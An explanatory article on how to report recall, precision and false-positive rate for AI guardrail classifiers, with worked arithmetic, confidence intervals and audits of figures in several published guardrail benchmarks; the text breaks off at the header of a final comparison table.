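# Reporting recall, precision and false-positive rate for AI guardrails: borrowed figures, local results and fair comparison

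## What do recall, precision and false-positive rate say about a guardrail?

A guardrail is a classifier that works alongside the chatbot or agent that answers the user, and labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Developers use guardrails to catch harassment, leaks of personal data, requests for weapon-making instructions and similar material. Three rates usually sum up how well a guardrail does this. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guardrail flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe items that the guardrail flags. A guardrail can do well on one of these rates and badly on another.

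A guardrail can screen the user's prompt before the main model reads it, or the model's response before the user reads it. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, screening prompts stops attacks early and saves the cost of running the main model, while screening responses catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's guardrail of that name, treats the two as separate classification tasks. In its example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The prompt is safe but the response is not, so recall measured on prompts is weak evidence of recall on responses.

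### From score to verdict

A guardrail's label often has a numerical score behind it. Llama Guard begins its output with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word is the score. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each harm category, such as harassment or self-harm, and one overall flag. When a service gives multiple category scores, Inan and colleagues use the highest as the item's score.

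A guardrail compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to flag an item. An item that scores 0.6 is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.7. Lowering the threshold can add flags on both unsafe and safe items but can't remove any, so neither recall nor FPR can fall. The recall and FPR at a fixed threshold are the guardrail's operating point, and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term in the same sense. The same threshold can give a different operating point after the underlying model changes. OpenAI warns developers that policies built on its category scores may need recalibration as it upgrades that model.

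Some guardrails have named settings instead of a numeric threshold. Qwen3Guard (Qwen Team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025) labels each item safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe, so the same model has two operating points.

### The confusion matrix and the metrics it yields

Testers score a guardrail by comparing its verdicts on test items with reference labels, which are usually human judgements. Unsafe is the positive class, so a "true positive" is a harmful item that the guardrail caught. A confusion matrix is a table of counts for the four possible outcomes. The one below uses results from *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) for a baseline guardrail on 607 test items.

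| | Guardrail flags | Guardrail passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe items** | 312 true positives (TP) | 57 false negatives (FN) | 369 |
| **Safe items** | 85 false positives (FP) | 153 true negatives (TN) | 238 |
| **Total** | 397 | 210 | 607 |

All the common metrics come from these four counts.

| Metric | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (true-positive rate, sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 312/369 = 84.6% |
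| False-negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 57/369 = 15.4% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 85/238 = 35.7% |
| Specificity | TN / (FP + TN) | 153/238 = 64.3% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 312/397 = 78.6% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 465/607 = 76.6% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 624/766 = 81.5% |

Recall and the false-negative rate add up to 100%, and so do specificity and the false-positive rate (FPR), so one figure from each pair is enough. The two kinds of error have different consequences. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) classes false negatives as residual risk (harmful content that gets through) and false positives as usability loss. Usability loss is easy to underestimate without experience of a deployed guardrail. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for a local linguistic context, includes FPR because false positives in its developers' deployments had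 annoyed users and raised maintenance costs.

Accuracy combines both kinds of error, so on a mostly safe dataset a guardrail can score well by flagging almost nothing. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, leaves out true negatives. Artificial Analysis ranks guardrails by average F1 but charts recall and specificity separately, because F1 does not show which kind of error a guardrail makes. F1 can also be high for a guardrail that flags every item. Its recall is 100% and its precision equals the prevalence π, the share of items that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested fourteen guardrails on 79,331 items, 54.7% of them unsafe. Flagging every item would have given an F1 of 0.71, higher than eight of the fourteen guardrails, and first place in the paper's ranking, which is by recall.

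Two further measures cover all thresholds at once. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against FPR, and it equals the chance that a randomly drawn unsafe item scores higher than a randomly drawn safe one. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Both measure how well the scores rank items, but neither gives the recall or FPR at the single threshold a guardrail uses in service. For example, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists an AUPRC for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but no recall or FPR for the flag that the service returns. A developer who blocks flagged messages cannot work out from these figures how many safe ones will be among them.

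AUROC and AUPRC can also differ widely for the same classifier. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, includes a simulated task with few positives in which AUROC is 0.95 and average precision, a metric closely related to AUPRC, is 0.32. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, prefer precision-recall curves for such data. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes that AUPRC is generally the better metric when positives are rare, and recommends measuring recall if recall is what matters.

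### Why precision depends on prevalence

Recall uses only the unsafe row of the confusion matrix and FPR only the safe row. Precision runs down a column and mixes the two, so it depends on how many unsafe and safe items there were to begin with. Let R stand for recall, F for FPR and π for prevalence. Among all items, the share that is both unsafe and flagged is Rπ, and the share that is both safe and flagged is F(1 − π). Precision is the first divided by the sum of the two:

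**P = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π))**

Take a guardrail with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 2%, and run it on 100,000 items.

| Prevalence | Unsafe items flagged | Safe items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 7% | 6,300 | 1,860 | 77% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

The guardrail is the same in every row, but at 50% prevalence nearly every flag is right, while at 0.1% there are about 22 false alarms for each harmful item caught. The odds form of the formula shows why: P/(1 − P) = (R/F) × π/(1 − π). The ratio R/F, here 45, comes from the guardrail, and the prevalence odds, π/(1 − π), come from the data. Precision drops below one half when prevalence falls below F/(R + F), or about 2.2% in this example.

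At low prevalence, lowering FPR therefore improves precision more than raising recall does. At 0.1% prevalence, raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Reaching 50% precision with recall still at 90% would take an FPR of about 0.09%. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the same formula to detectors of AI-generated images. At 1% prevalence, one detector has a precision of 0.57 and an ensemble of detectors has 0.13, because the ensemble's FPR is 9.4 times as high.

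Measurements of this effect are rare because they need a reliable label for every flagged item. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) reports a case from finance, in which a detector looked for price jumps at official economic announcements and published calendars showed which detections were real. The detector was run on three pools of time windows, in which 100%, 82% and 10.5% of windows held an announcement. Its precision was 100%, 91% and 18% respectively. The formula predicted 17.7% for the third pool, while averaging the first two results would have given 95.5%, about five times the measured precision.

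### Recovering an FPR that a report leaves out

The formula can be solved for F:

**F = Rπ(1 − P) / (P(1 − π))**

If a report gives precision, recall and prevalence for the same data and the same setting, readers can calculate the FPR from them. For example, NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance*, part of the documentation for its library for adding guardrails to applications, includes a January 2024 table of results on ToxicChat, a dataset of real user prompts to a public chatbot demo. The figures illustrate the arithmetic, but they are too old to be a guide to current products. The table compares two guardrails. One is a "self check", which prompts a general language model to decide whether the input may go through, as NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* explains. The model in this test was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The other guardrail is the original Llama Guard.

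Of the 10,165 prompts, 730 (7.2%) are harmful and 9,435 are not.

| | Self check | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Published recall | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Published precision | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Harmful prompts flagged (recall × 730) | about 620 | about 321 |
| All flags (previous row ÷ precision) | about 3,880 | about 479 |
| Safe prompts flagged | about 3,260 | about 158 |
| Implied FPR (previous row ÷ 9,435) | about 35% | about 1.7% |

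The published values have two decimals, so the self check's FPR could be anywhere from 33% to 36%. The accuracy column on the same page lists 66.5% for the self check, which means about 3,405 errors. About 110 of those were harmful prompts it missed, which leaves 3,295 false positives, or 34.9% of the safe prompts. The same calculation with Llama Guard's accuracy of 94.4% again gives an FPR of 1.7%.

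NVIDIA itself calls the self check's behaviour "overly defensive". Going by the implied FPR, it flagged about one in three harmless prompts. Llama Guard had much higher accuracy but missed 56% of the harmful prompts. High accuracy is weak evidence of detection here, because a guardrail that flagged nothing would have scored 92.8% on this dataset.

The self check and the baseline in *COGNIT-Guard* have similar recall (85% and 84.6%) and FPR (about 35% and 35.7%), but their published precisions are 16% and 79%. Almost all of this fivefold gap comes from the share of unsafe items in the test sets, which is 7% for the self check and 61% for the baseline. Because the two guardrails were tested on different items, they may not be equally good despite their similar recall and FPR.

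The same calculation gives an estimate of FPR for the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, which reports recall and precision but no FPR. By this estimate, Qwen3Guard, which ranks first with a recall of 84%, flagged about 46% of the safe items. Llama Guard 4, near the bottom with a recall of 33%, flagged about 11%. Harsh and colleagues also scored Qwen3Guard with controversial items counted as safe, which lowered its recall to 47% and its implied FPR to about 7%. They say the stricter setting reduces precision by 20 points, which sounds milder than a rise in FPR from 7% to 46%.

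A false-positive rate can't be calculated from a dataset that contains only unsafe items, because there are no safe items for the guardrail to flag by mistake. For the same reason, precision on such a dataset is always 100%, however well or badly the guardrail performs.

### What still moves recall and FPR

Prevalence does not appear in the formulas for recall and FPR. Doubling the number of safe items doubles both the false positives and the true negatives, so the FPR stays the same, provided that the new items are of the same kind as the old ones. In practice they seldom are. In Huang and colleagues' counts, the detector's recall was 90% in the first pool and about 67% in the other two, although they write that recall and FPR carry over from one pool to another while precision does not.

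Guardrails show larger shifts. The second table on NVIDIA's page covers 1,680 prompts that OpenAI released for testing moderation systems. Llama Guard's recall is 0.66 on this dataset, compared with 0.44 on the first, and its implied FPR is about 11%, compared with 1.7%. (The page lists 552 harmful prompts but gives their share as 31.1%, which would be 522 prompts. Either count gives an FPR between 10% and 12%.) Lowering the threshold would also raise both rates, but here only the data and their labels differ.

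Overall recall is an average of the recalls on each kind of unsafe item, weighted by how many of each kind the test's creators included. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, Llama Guard 4's recall is 92% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests written to test AI models, and 63% on BeaverTails, a human-annotated set. It is 22% on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of naturally occurring text. Overall recall is only 33% because RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the unsafe items. If the benchmark's four datasets counted equally, the same verdicts would give 68%. Some of the gap between datasets may also come from the labels, since RealToxicityPrompts uses an automatic toxicity score to determine which items count as unsafe.

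FPR likewise depends on how difficult the safe items are. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) subtracted the share of benign prompts that each guardrail blocked from the share of harmful prompts that it blocked. With ordinary benign prompts, the difference was 87 points for one text guardrail and 80 for another. With benign prompts chosen to look suspicious, it fell to 22 and 71. The harmful prompts were the same in both comparisons, so FPR rose by the full amount of the drop, 65 points for the first guardrail and 9 for the second.

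## What must be stated beside each figure?

Readers cannot check, reuse or compare a recall of 90% unless they know how the testers obtained it. The minimum record for each reported rate has eight items.

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Raw counts | The two whole numbers behind the rate, such as 1 false positive among 238 safe items |
| Prevalence | The numbers of unsafe and safe items in the test set |
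| Threshold | Its value or the named setting, and the data on which the testers chose it |
| Guardrail version | Model size, release or code commit, and the instructions and mode in which it ran |
| Dataset | Revision, split and any filtering |
| Side | Whether the guardrail judged prompts, responses or both |
| Label mapping | The rule that turns each category into safe or unsafe, and which class is positive |
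| Unreadable outputs | How many outputs held no usable verdict, and how the testers scored them |

The rate should also have a confidence interval beside it. If the guardrail's verdicts vary from run to run, the number of runs and the spread of their results should appear there too.

### Raw counts

Counts let readers check whether a report's figures agree with each other. Harsh and colleagues report recall, precision and a confusion matrix for each of fourteen guardrails, but they give the matrices in percentages rather than counts. The confusion matrix matches the recall and precision for Qwen3Guard, but not for the other thirteen, where they imply different false-positive rates. Llama Guard 4's recall and precision imply a false-positive rate of 11%, while its confusion matrix implies 27%. For Google's ShieldGemma, the rates are 12% and 26%. These gaps are too large to be rounding errors,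 and without the counts nobody outside the project can tell which figures are right.

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found a larger error in the published figures for DonkeyRail, a public classifier meant to stop malicious instructions that spread from one AI email assistant to the next. DonkeyRail uses up to three standard measures of text overlap to compare an assistant's reply with the stored emails the assistant retrieved, and flags replies that look copied. The public code has 21 configurations, with three types of classifier trained on each of the seven possible combinations of those measures. Xiao rebuilt all 21 and found that the published recall and FPR did not come from counting.

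To get an FPR by counting, testers apply the threshold to every safe item and divide the number of flags by the number of safe items. The result changes only when the threshold passes a safe item's score, so the FPR moves in steps. DonkeyRail's code worked from the ROC curve (the curve of recall against FPR), which has one point for each threshold at which the verdicts change. If none of those thresholds was exactly 0.5, the code took the rates from a straight line between the points for the thresholds just above and below 0.5.

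The most striking result was for a decision stump (a decision tree with one yes-or-no test) trained on one of the overlap measures. Its published FPR at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.500036 (about 50%), but counting gives 23 false positives among 1,500 safe replies (1.5%).

A stump can output only two scores, which explains the size of the error. Suppose the scores are 0.01 and 0.98. A threshold of 0.01 flags every reply, so the FPR is 100%. A threshold of 0.5 or 0.98 flags only the high-scoring replies, so the FPR is 1.5%. But a straight line from 100% down to 1.5% gives an FPR of about 50% near the middle. The error did not show up in recall, because recall is close to 100% at both ends of the line (counting gives 1,491 of 1,495).

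Direct counting changed the FPR in 19 of the 21 configurations, and changed either the FPR or the recall in all 21. Some changes were small, such as the FPR of the logistic classifier that uses all three overlap measures, which went from 2.16% to 1.93% (29/1,500). Its AUROC stayed at 0.998 because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the replies.

The denominator alone would have been enough to catch the mistake. A rate multiplied by its denominator must give a whole number, apart from rounding, but 0.500036 × 1,500 is 750.05. Anyone who reports a result as a fraction, such as 23/1,500, must first count the cases.

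### Prevalence, and datasets that contain only attacks

Precision depends on the share of items that are unsafe, so a precision figure has no clear meaning without the numbers of unsafe and safe items. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, an item from RealToxicityPrompts counts as unsafe if its toxicity score is above 0.5, but they also tried other cut-offs. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the unsafe share of the benchmark from 90.6% to 24.4%. Qwen3Guard's verdicts stayed the same, but its precision fell from 96.5% to 33.8% and its recall rose from 71% to 92%.

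A dataset that contains only attacks can measure recall but not FPR. Precision is always 100%, accuracy equals recall, and F1 is 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall, so these metrics add no information. For example, Qwen3Guard's recall on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, is 54.6%, and its F1 of 70.6% follows directly from that. A guardrail that flags every message would score 100% on all four metrics.

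Pooling attack-only data with other data inflates precision in a way the pooled figure doesn't show. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, all 35,938 safe items come from RealToxicityPrompts, while the other three datasets add 11,810 unsafe items. Qwen3Guard's precision is 60.5% on RealToxicityPrompts but 68.8% on the whole benchmark, because the other three datasets can add true positives but not false positives.

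When data contain only safe items, FPR can be measured but recall cannot. Xiao also tested DonkeyRail on replies from two language models. One model never passed on the malicious instruction in 72 attempts, so DonkeyRail had nothing to detect. Xiao therefore lists recall for that model as not applicable, since "0%" or "100%" would have been wrong. DonkeyRail's FPR on the same model's legitimate replies was 51%.

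### Threshold, version and data

A threshold chosen on the test items is fitted to those items, so the resulting rates tend to be better than the guardrail will achieve on new ones. The record therefore needs to state both the threshold's value and the data used to choose it. Xiao gives the full rule for one threshold, which is set just above the fourth-highest of DonkeyRail's scores on 192 legitimate calibration replies, so that at most three of those replies (1.6%) can trigger a flag. Xiao fixed this rule before collecting the data, and it uses no test replies or attack results. *COGNIT-Guard* also uses a separate validation split, although its threshold determines when a fast classifier passes a query to a slower model.

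A guardrail's name is rarely enough to identify it. Harsh and colleagues list DynaGuard with 8 billion parameters in their overview of models but with 4 billion in their implementation notes. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the guardrail, reports an F1 of 80.8% for the larger version and 74.5% for the smaller on the same safety test.

The record should also give the mode the guardrail ran in, because the mode can change the score. GuardReasoner, for example, can write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. On DynaBench, a test of compliance with custom policies, Hoover and colleagues measured an F1 of 51.1% for GuardReasoner without the reasoning and 22.0% with it. But on XSTest, a set built to reveal exaggerated caution, its F1 was 78.4% without the reasoning and 93.5% with it. For a hosted model, the record should also give the date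 of the run, because the model's name may be an alias that the provider can point at a new version.

A dataset's name is also not enough, because a paper may use only part of the dataset. Harsh and colleagues kept 103 of HarmBench's 400 items, leaving out copyright, cybercrime and misinformation, and 154 of StrongREJECT's 313. Their choice is reasonable for a benchmark about violence, hate and self-harm, but "recall on HarmBench" in their tables refers to about a quarter of HarmBench. That figure and a recall on all 400 items are results from different tests.

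### Side and label mapping

Some guardrails judge the prompt and the response in one pass and return two verdicts, so testers have to state which verdict they scored. The reference label should cover the same text as that verdict. Harsh and colleagues say they evaluate only prompts, yet their labels for RealToxicityPrompts average the toxicity of each prompt with that of its continuation. If the guardrails received only the prompt, the label depends partly on text they were not given, and some of their apparent errors may be correct verdicts on the prompt.

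How a guardrail's labels map to "safe" and "unsafe" can determine what a benchmark measures. One of the fourteen guardrails, PoliteGuard, is a politeness classifier with four labels. Harsh and colleagues count "impolite" as unsafe and the other three as safe, so a polite request for help with a violent crime would count as safe by design. DuoGuard estimates a probability for each of twelve risk categories, and it counts as flagging an item if any of them exceeds 0.5.

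The mapping must also show which class is positive. Hoover and colleagues had DynaGuard check 541 responses by a small language model for compliance with instructions. It flagged 157 of the 232 responses that broke an instruction and 43 of the 309 that did not, for a recall of 67.7% and an FPR of 13.9%. Their confusion matrix uses "true" for a violation, but the summary of counts beside it uses "true" for compliance. With compliance as the positive class, the same verdicts would give a recall of 86.1% and an FPR of 32.3%.

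### Unreadable outputs

Many guardrails are language models that write their verdict as text, and sometimes the text contains no verdict. Testers can leave such items out, count them as passes or count them as flags. Harsh and colleagues left them out, which appears to have greatly affected the figures for one guardrail.

GuardReasoner's recall in the main results is 51.1%, so it missed 48.9% of the unsafe items included in that calculation. The separate analysis of missed items divides by all 43,393 unsafe items and gives a miss rate of 39.0%. For the other thirteen guardrails, the two calculations agree to within a quarter of a percentage point. The most likely explanation is that GuardReasoner gave no usable verdict on about 20% of the unsafe items, in which case both figures can be right. Its recall would then be 51% if those items are left out, 41% if they count as passes and 61% if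 they count as flags. GuardReasoner ranks tenth of fourteen by recall in the main results and eighth in the analysis of missed items.

Unreadable outputs are best scored according to how the application handles them. If it lets a message through when it can't parse the guardrail's answer, an unreadable output on an unsafe item is a miss. If it blocks the message, an unreadable output on a safe item is a false positive. Leaving these items out doesn't reflect what the application does in either case.

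Hoover and colleagues met a similar problem with NemoGuard, an NVIDIA guardrail that returns its verdicts in a structured format. They reproduced all of its published scores except one, an F1 of 77.5% on the WildGuard test set, where they measured 64.5%. Some outputs had a verdict on the user's message but none on the response. They don't show that these missing verdicts explain the whole 13-point gap, but readers could have checked this easily if both reports had included a count of unreadable outputs.

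### How much the number of items limits a rate

A rate measured on a few hundred items is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how rough it is. For recall and FPR, the Wilson score interval is a good default. Let k be the number of flagged items among n, and let z be 1.96 for 95% confidence.

**Centre = (k + z²/2) / (n + z²)**

**Half-width = z / (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)**

*COGNIT-Guard* reports 1 false positive among 238 safe prompts, an FPR of 0.42%. The interval's centre is 2.92/241.84, or 1.21%, and its half-width is 1.13%, so it runs from about 0.07% to 2.3%. The true rate could be more than five times the published one. Over a million safe prompts, the interval corresponds to between about 700 and 23,000 false alarms.

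The textbook alternative is the normal approximation, which takes the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the same data it gives −0.4% to 1.2%, but an FPR cannot be negative. When there are no false positives, the standard error is zero and the interval is a single point. Metere (2026) prefers the Wilson interval for this reason in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, a test of security software for AI agents in which many false-positive counts were zero.

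When k is zero, the lower end of the Wilson interval is 0 and the upper end simplifies to **z² / (n + z²)**.

| Safe items, none flagged | Upper 95% bound on FPR |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 238 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.38% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% |

Metere's figure of 3.6% for 100 items comes from the exact binomial interval, a slightly different method. The difference in results is harmless, but it is a reason to name the method.

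The row for 238 items also comes from *COGNIT-Guard*, which reports an FPR of 0.00% for a second model on the same safe prompts. The second model's upper bound is 1.6%, well above the first model's FPR of 0.42%, although the two results differ by only one prompt. The paper also reports an FPR of 0.00% for a live test on 130 queries. Accuracy was 99.23%, so one query was misjudged, and it must have been unsafe because there were no false positives. At most 129 queries were therefore safe, which puts the upper bound at 2.9% or higher.

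The formula also shows how large a test needs to be. At 0.1% prevalence and 90% recall, 50% precision requires an FPR of about 0.09%. To support that FPR at 95% confidence, testers would need to run about 4,300 safe items without a false positive. Perfect recall needs the same caution. Qwen3Guard flagged all 103 HarmBench items that Harsh and colleagues kept, but the lower bound on its recall is 96.4%.

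None of these intervals accounts for labelling errors. Two annotators labelled every prompt in the *COGNIT-Guard* dataset and a third settled disagreements, which is more care than many datasets receive. But a single unsafe prompt mislabelled as safe could account for the paper's only false positive.

### When the items are not independent

The Wilson interval assumes that each item is an independent draw. Test sets often break this assumption because their creators write a few prompts and then generate paraphrases of each. A guardrail that flags one paraphrase will probably flag the others, so ten paraphrases provide less information than ten unrelated prompts.

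A cluster bootstrap allows for this. Xiao's test of DonkeyRail on legitimate replies used 24 request templates with eight replies each, and DonkeyRail flagged 70 of the 192 replies, or 36.5%. Xiao drew 24 templates at random with replacement, kept all eight replies for each template drawn, and computed the FPR. Xiao repeated this 4,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 21.9% to 51.6%. A Wilson interval on the same counts would be less than half as wide, from 30% to 43%. By this comparison, the 192 replies give about as much precision as 40 independent ones.

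Most of the flags fell on two of the four tasks. DonkeyRail flagged 37 of 48 replies that quoted an email at the user's request and 31 of 48 that reused an email as a template. It flagged 2 of the 48 paraphrases and none of the 48 ordinary acknowledgements. Xiao's bootstrap lets the mix of tasks vary from draw to draw, so its interval is probably wider than one for a fixed mix.

Accounting for clustering does not always change the interval much. DonkeyRail caught 11 of the 19 replies that spread the malicious instruction. Xiao resampled twelve groups of attack variants and got a bootstrap interval for recall of 35.0% to 76.9%. The Wilson interval, which treats the replies as independent, is 36% to 77%. Both are wide mainly because there are only 19 positives.

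The bootstrap fails when the count is zero, because every resample also contains zero flags and the interval has zero width. A cautious substitute is the zero-event formula with the number of clusters in place of n. The 48 ordinary acknowledgements came from six templates. Treating them as 48 independent items gives an upper bound of 7.4%, and treating them as six gives 39%. The second figure is a worst case because it assumes that replies from one template always get the same verdict, but reporting only the first may overstate what the test supports.

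The same caution applies to Metere's largest test, which used 10,000 legitimate messages in each condition and gave an upper bound of 0.04% on the false-positive rate. A program generated those messages from templates, so the bound is very weak evidence about the false-positive rate on live traffic. Metere describes the result as evidence about the patterns the software was built to recognise, and tests generalisation separately with messages written by language models.

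### Spread between repeat runs

A guardrail that generates text with some randomness can give different verdicts on the same item. Hoover and colleagues ran each guardrail two to six times per dataset with different random seeds. They used each model's recommended settings, or a temperature of 0.6 if there were none (temperature controls how random the output is). They published the standard deviation of F1 across the runs.

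| Guardrail | Standard deviation of F1 on six safety datasets | On DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 0.07 to 0.54 points | 0.41 |
| WildGuard | 0.34 to 1.85 | 18.59 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.53 to 1.85 | 5.70 |
| NemoGuard | 1.50 to 7.71 | 9.22 |
| ShieldGemma | 5.33 to 11.23 | 11.91 |

ShieldGemma's standard deviation is between 5 and 12 points on every dataset, and its best and worst runs are even further apart. It was run only twice on BeaverTails, where a standard deviation of 7.75 means the two runs differed by at least 11 points. On HarmBench, its mean F1 over six runs was 44.1%, with a 95% interval for the mean of roughly 35% to 53%. A tester who ran ShieldGemma only once could have honestly reported almost any figure in that range.

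WildGuard's F1 varied little between runs on the safety datasets, which resemble its training task, but varied widely on DynaBench's custom policies, where its mean was only 20.9%. A guardrail that is stable on one dataset may therefore need repeat runs on another. Variation between runs also puts close rankings in doubt. NemoGuard's average F1 on the safety datasets is 72.3% and LlamaGuard3's is 72.1%, but NemoGuard's standard deviation is more than 7 points on two of the six datasets.

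Setting the temperature to zero, as Harsh and colleagues did, removes most of this variation. This makes the score easier to reproduce, but the score describes the deployed guardrail only if the application uses the same setting. The Wilson interval is still needed alongside repeat runs because it shows how much the result depends on which items were in the test, whereas repeat runs show only how much the guardrail varies on the same items.

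### Which metric should lead?

Most reports rank guardrails by a single number, and benchmark authors disagree about which one to use. Harsh and colleagues rank by recall, while Artificial Analysis and some public leaderboards use F1. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests 19 guardrails on a benchmark built from published safety policies, and uses recall, false-positive rate and F1 together.

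The number of false alarms a guardrail raises for each harmful message it catches depends on prevalence. Harsh and colleagues compare Qwen3Guard's two settings and conclude that the stricter one's extra catches outweigh its extra false positives, because a missed harmful message does more damage than a false alarm. That is often true of one miss and one false alarm, but the stricter setting can add many false alarms for each extra catch. On their benchmark, where 55% of items are unsafe, it adds about 0.9. In traffic with 1% unsafe items, the same two operating points imply about 104. Whether the stricter setting is right depends on the service, and recall alone can't settle it. It might still be right where a miss could lead to a death.

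A ranking by recall also rewards guardrails that flag indiscriminately. PoliteGuard, the politeness classifier, ranks ninth of fourteen with a recall of 59%, two places above ShieldGemma with 45%. Their published precision implies that PoliteGuard flagged about 54% of the safe items and ShieldGemma about 12%, so PoliteGuard was barely better than chance at telling unsafe items from safe ones. Recall should be the main figure only on attack-only data, where it is the only rate available.

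F1 partly accounts for false positives, and testers can compute it for any guardrail because it needs only verdicts. Some who rank by F1 reject AUPRC because they find that it overemphasises precision and hides poor recall. They have a point, since a guardrail can rank items well enough to have an excellent AUPRC and still miss most harmful messages because its threshold is too high. But recall at the working threshold would show this problem more directly than F1.

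F1 has a weakness of its own, which is visible when it is written in terms of recall R, false-positive rate F and prevalence π:

**F1 = 2Rπ / (Rπ + π + F(1 − π))**

A guardrail with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 2% has an F1 of 94% at 50% prevalence and 8% at 0.1%. In the real verdicts that Harsh and colleagues analysed, F1 also changes with the toxicity cut-off. Qwen3Guard has the highest F1 of the fourteen guardrails at a cut-off of 0.3, but only the tenth highest at 0.7. Harsh and colleagues defend their cut-off of 0.5 partly by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their own figures it peaks at 0.4 for each of the five guardrails with the highest recall. Even a peak at 0.5 would be a poor reason to choose that cut-off, because the guardrails' performance would then determine which items count as unsafe.

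Even on identical items, guardrails with similar F1 scores can have very different false-positive rates. PoliteGuard's F1 is 57.8% and ShieldGemma's is 58.6%, but one flags more than four times as many safe items as the other.

Kang and colleagues give the better argument for their choice of metrics. Recall shows how much unsafe content gets through, and FPR shows how often a guardrail blocks legitimate use. They leave out AUPRC for two reasons. Some commercial guardrails, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, return verdicts without scores, so AUPRC can't be computed for them. This is decisive for a benchmark that includes such products. Kang and colleagues also doubt that the probabilities from language-model guardrails are calibrated, meaning that 80% of items scored 0.8 are unsafe. This reason is weaker, since AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores.

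The paper's main results table, however, reports only F1 and recall. On rules based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, WildGuard has the highest recall at 90.2%, with an F1 of 66.4%. MD-Judge 2 has a recall of 84.9% and an F1 of 81.7%. Precision can be calculated as F1 × R/(2R − F1), which gives 53% for WildGuard and 79% for MD-Judge 2. If half of the items are unsafe, as the authors' aim of a balanced test set suggests, WildGuard flagged about 81% of the safe items and MD-Judge 2 about 23%. A buyer would have to do this arithmetic to see that choosing WildGuard over MD-Judge 2 for its recall would gain five percentage points of detection but more than triple the false alarms.

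Recall and FPR at the same threshold, each with its counts, are therefore the most useful figures to put first. Readers can use them to calculate F1 for the test set or the precision to expect at their own prevalence, but they can't work out either rate from an F1 score alone.

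## Why does the same guardrail score differently in different reports?

Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B has an F1 of 53.8% on ToxicChat in one report and 29.9% in another. The higher figure appears in a table in *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025), which describes an open-source guardrail platform. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) got the lower one in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, where they tested their own small guardrail for Russian and English against 34 others. Qwen3Guard 8B also scores lower in the newer report, with an F1 of 58%, compared with 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode in the older one.

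The two reports' scores agree on the prompts of Aegis 2.0, a safety dataset from NVIDIA. Both reports give Llama Guard 3 about 76%, and the newer report's 86% for Qwen3Guard 8B matches the older strict-mode figure. Whatever went wrong on ToxicChat didn't affect these scores, which narrows the possible causes.

### Who measured the older figures?

Wang and Li write that they evaluated OpenGuardrails "following the methodology of Qwen3Guard". They don't say whether they ran the competing guardrails themselves, and they give no splits, row counts or settings. Their English tables have 13 rows for competitors, scored on six prompt datasets and four response datasets. All 130 scores match the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* to the last decimal place, which shows that Wang and Li took them from that report.

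Two slips also point to copying. The 13 scores in Wang and Li's table for Chinese prompts are the same as the Qwen Team's scores for responses from a Chinese translation of XSTest. In Wang and Li's multilingual table, the row for Qwen3Guard 4B in strict mode is the Qwen Team's row for the 8B model with one digit changed. Other rows in that table don't match the Qwen Team's at all. For Qwen3Guard 8B in loose mode on Arabic prompts, the Qwen Team reports 43.5% and Wang and Li report 88.1%.

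So the 53.8% for Llama Guard 3 is almost certainly the Qwen Team's measurement. Wang and Li seem to have measured only one ToxicChat score themselves, the 79.1% for their own guardrail. Oblakov and colleagues got 56% for the same guardrail.

### Where the ToxicChat gap lies

A third set of measurements helps locate the problem. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared a new guardrail with many of the same ones. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

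| Guardrail | Dataset | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Lek and colleagues | Oblakov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
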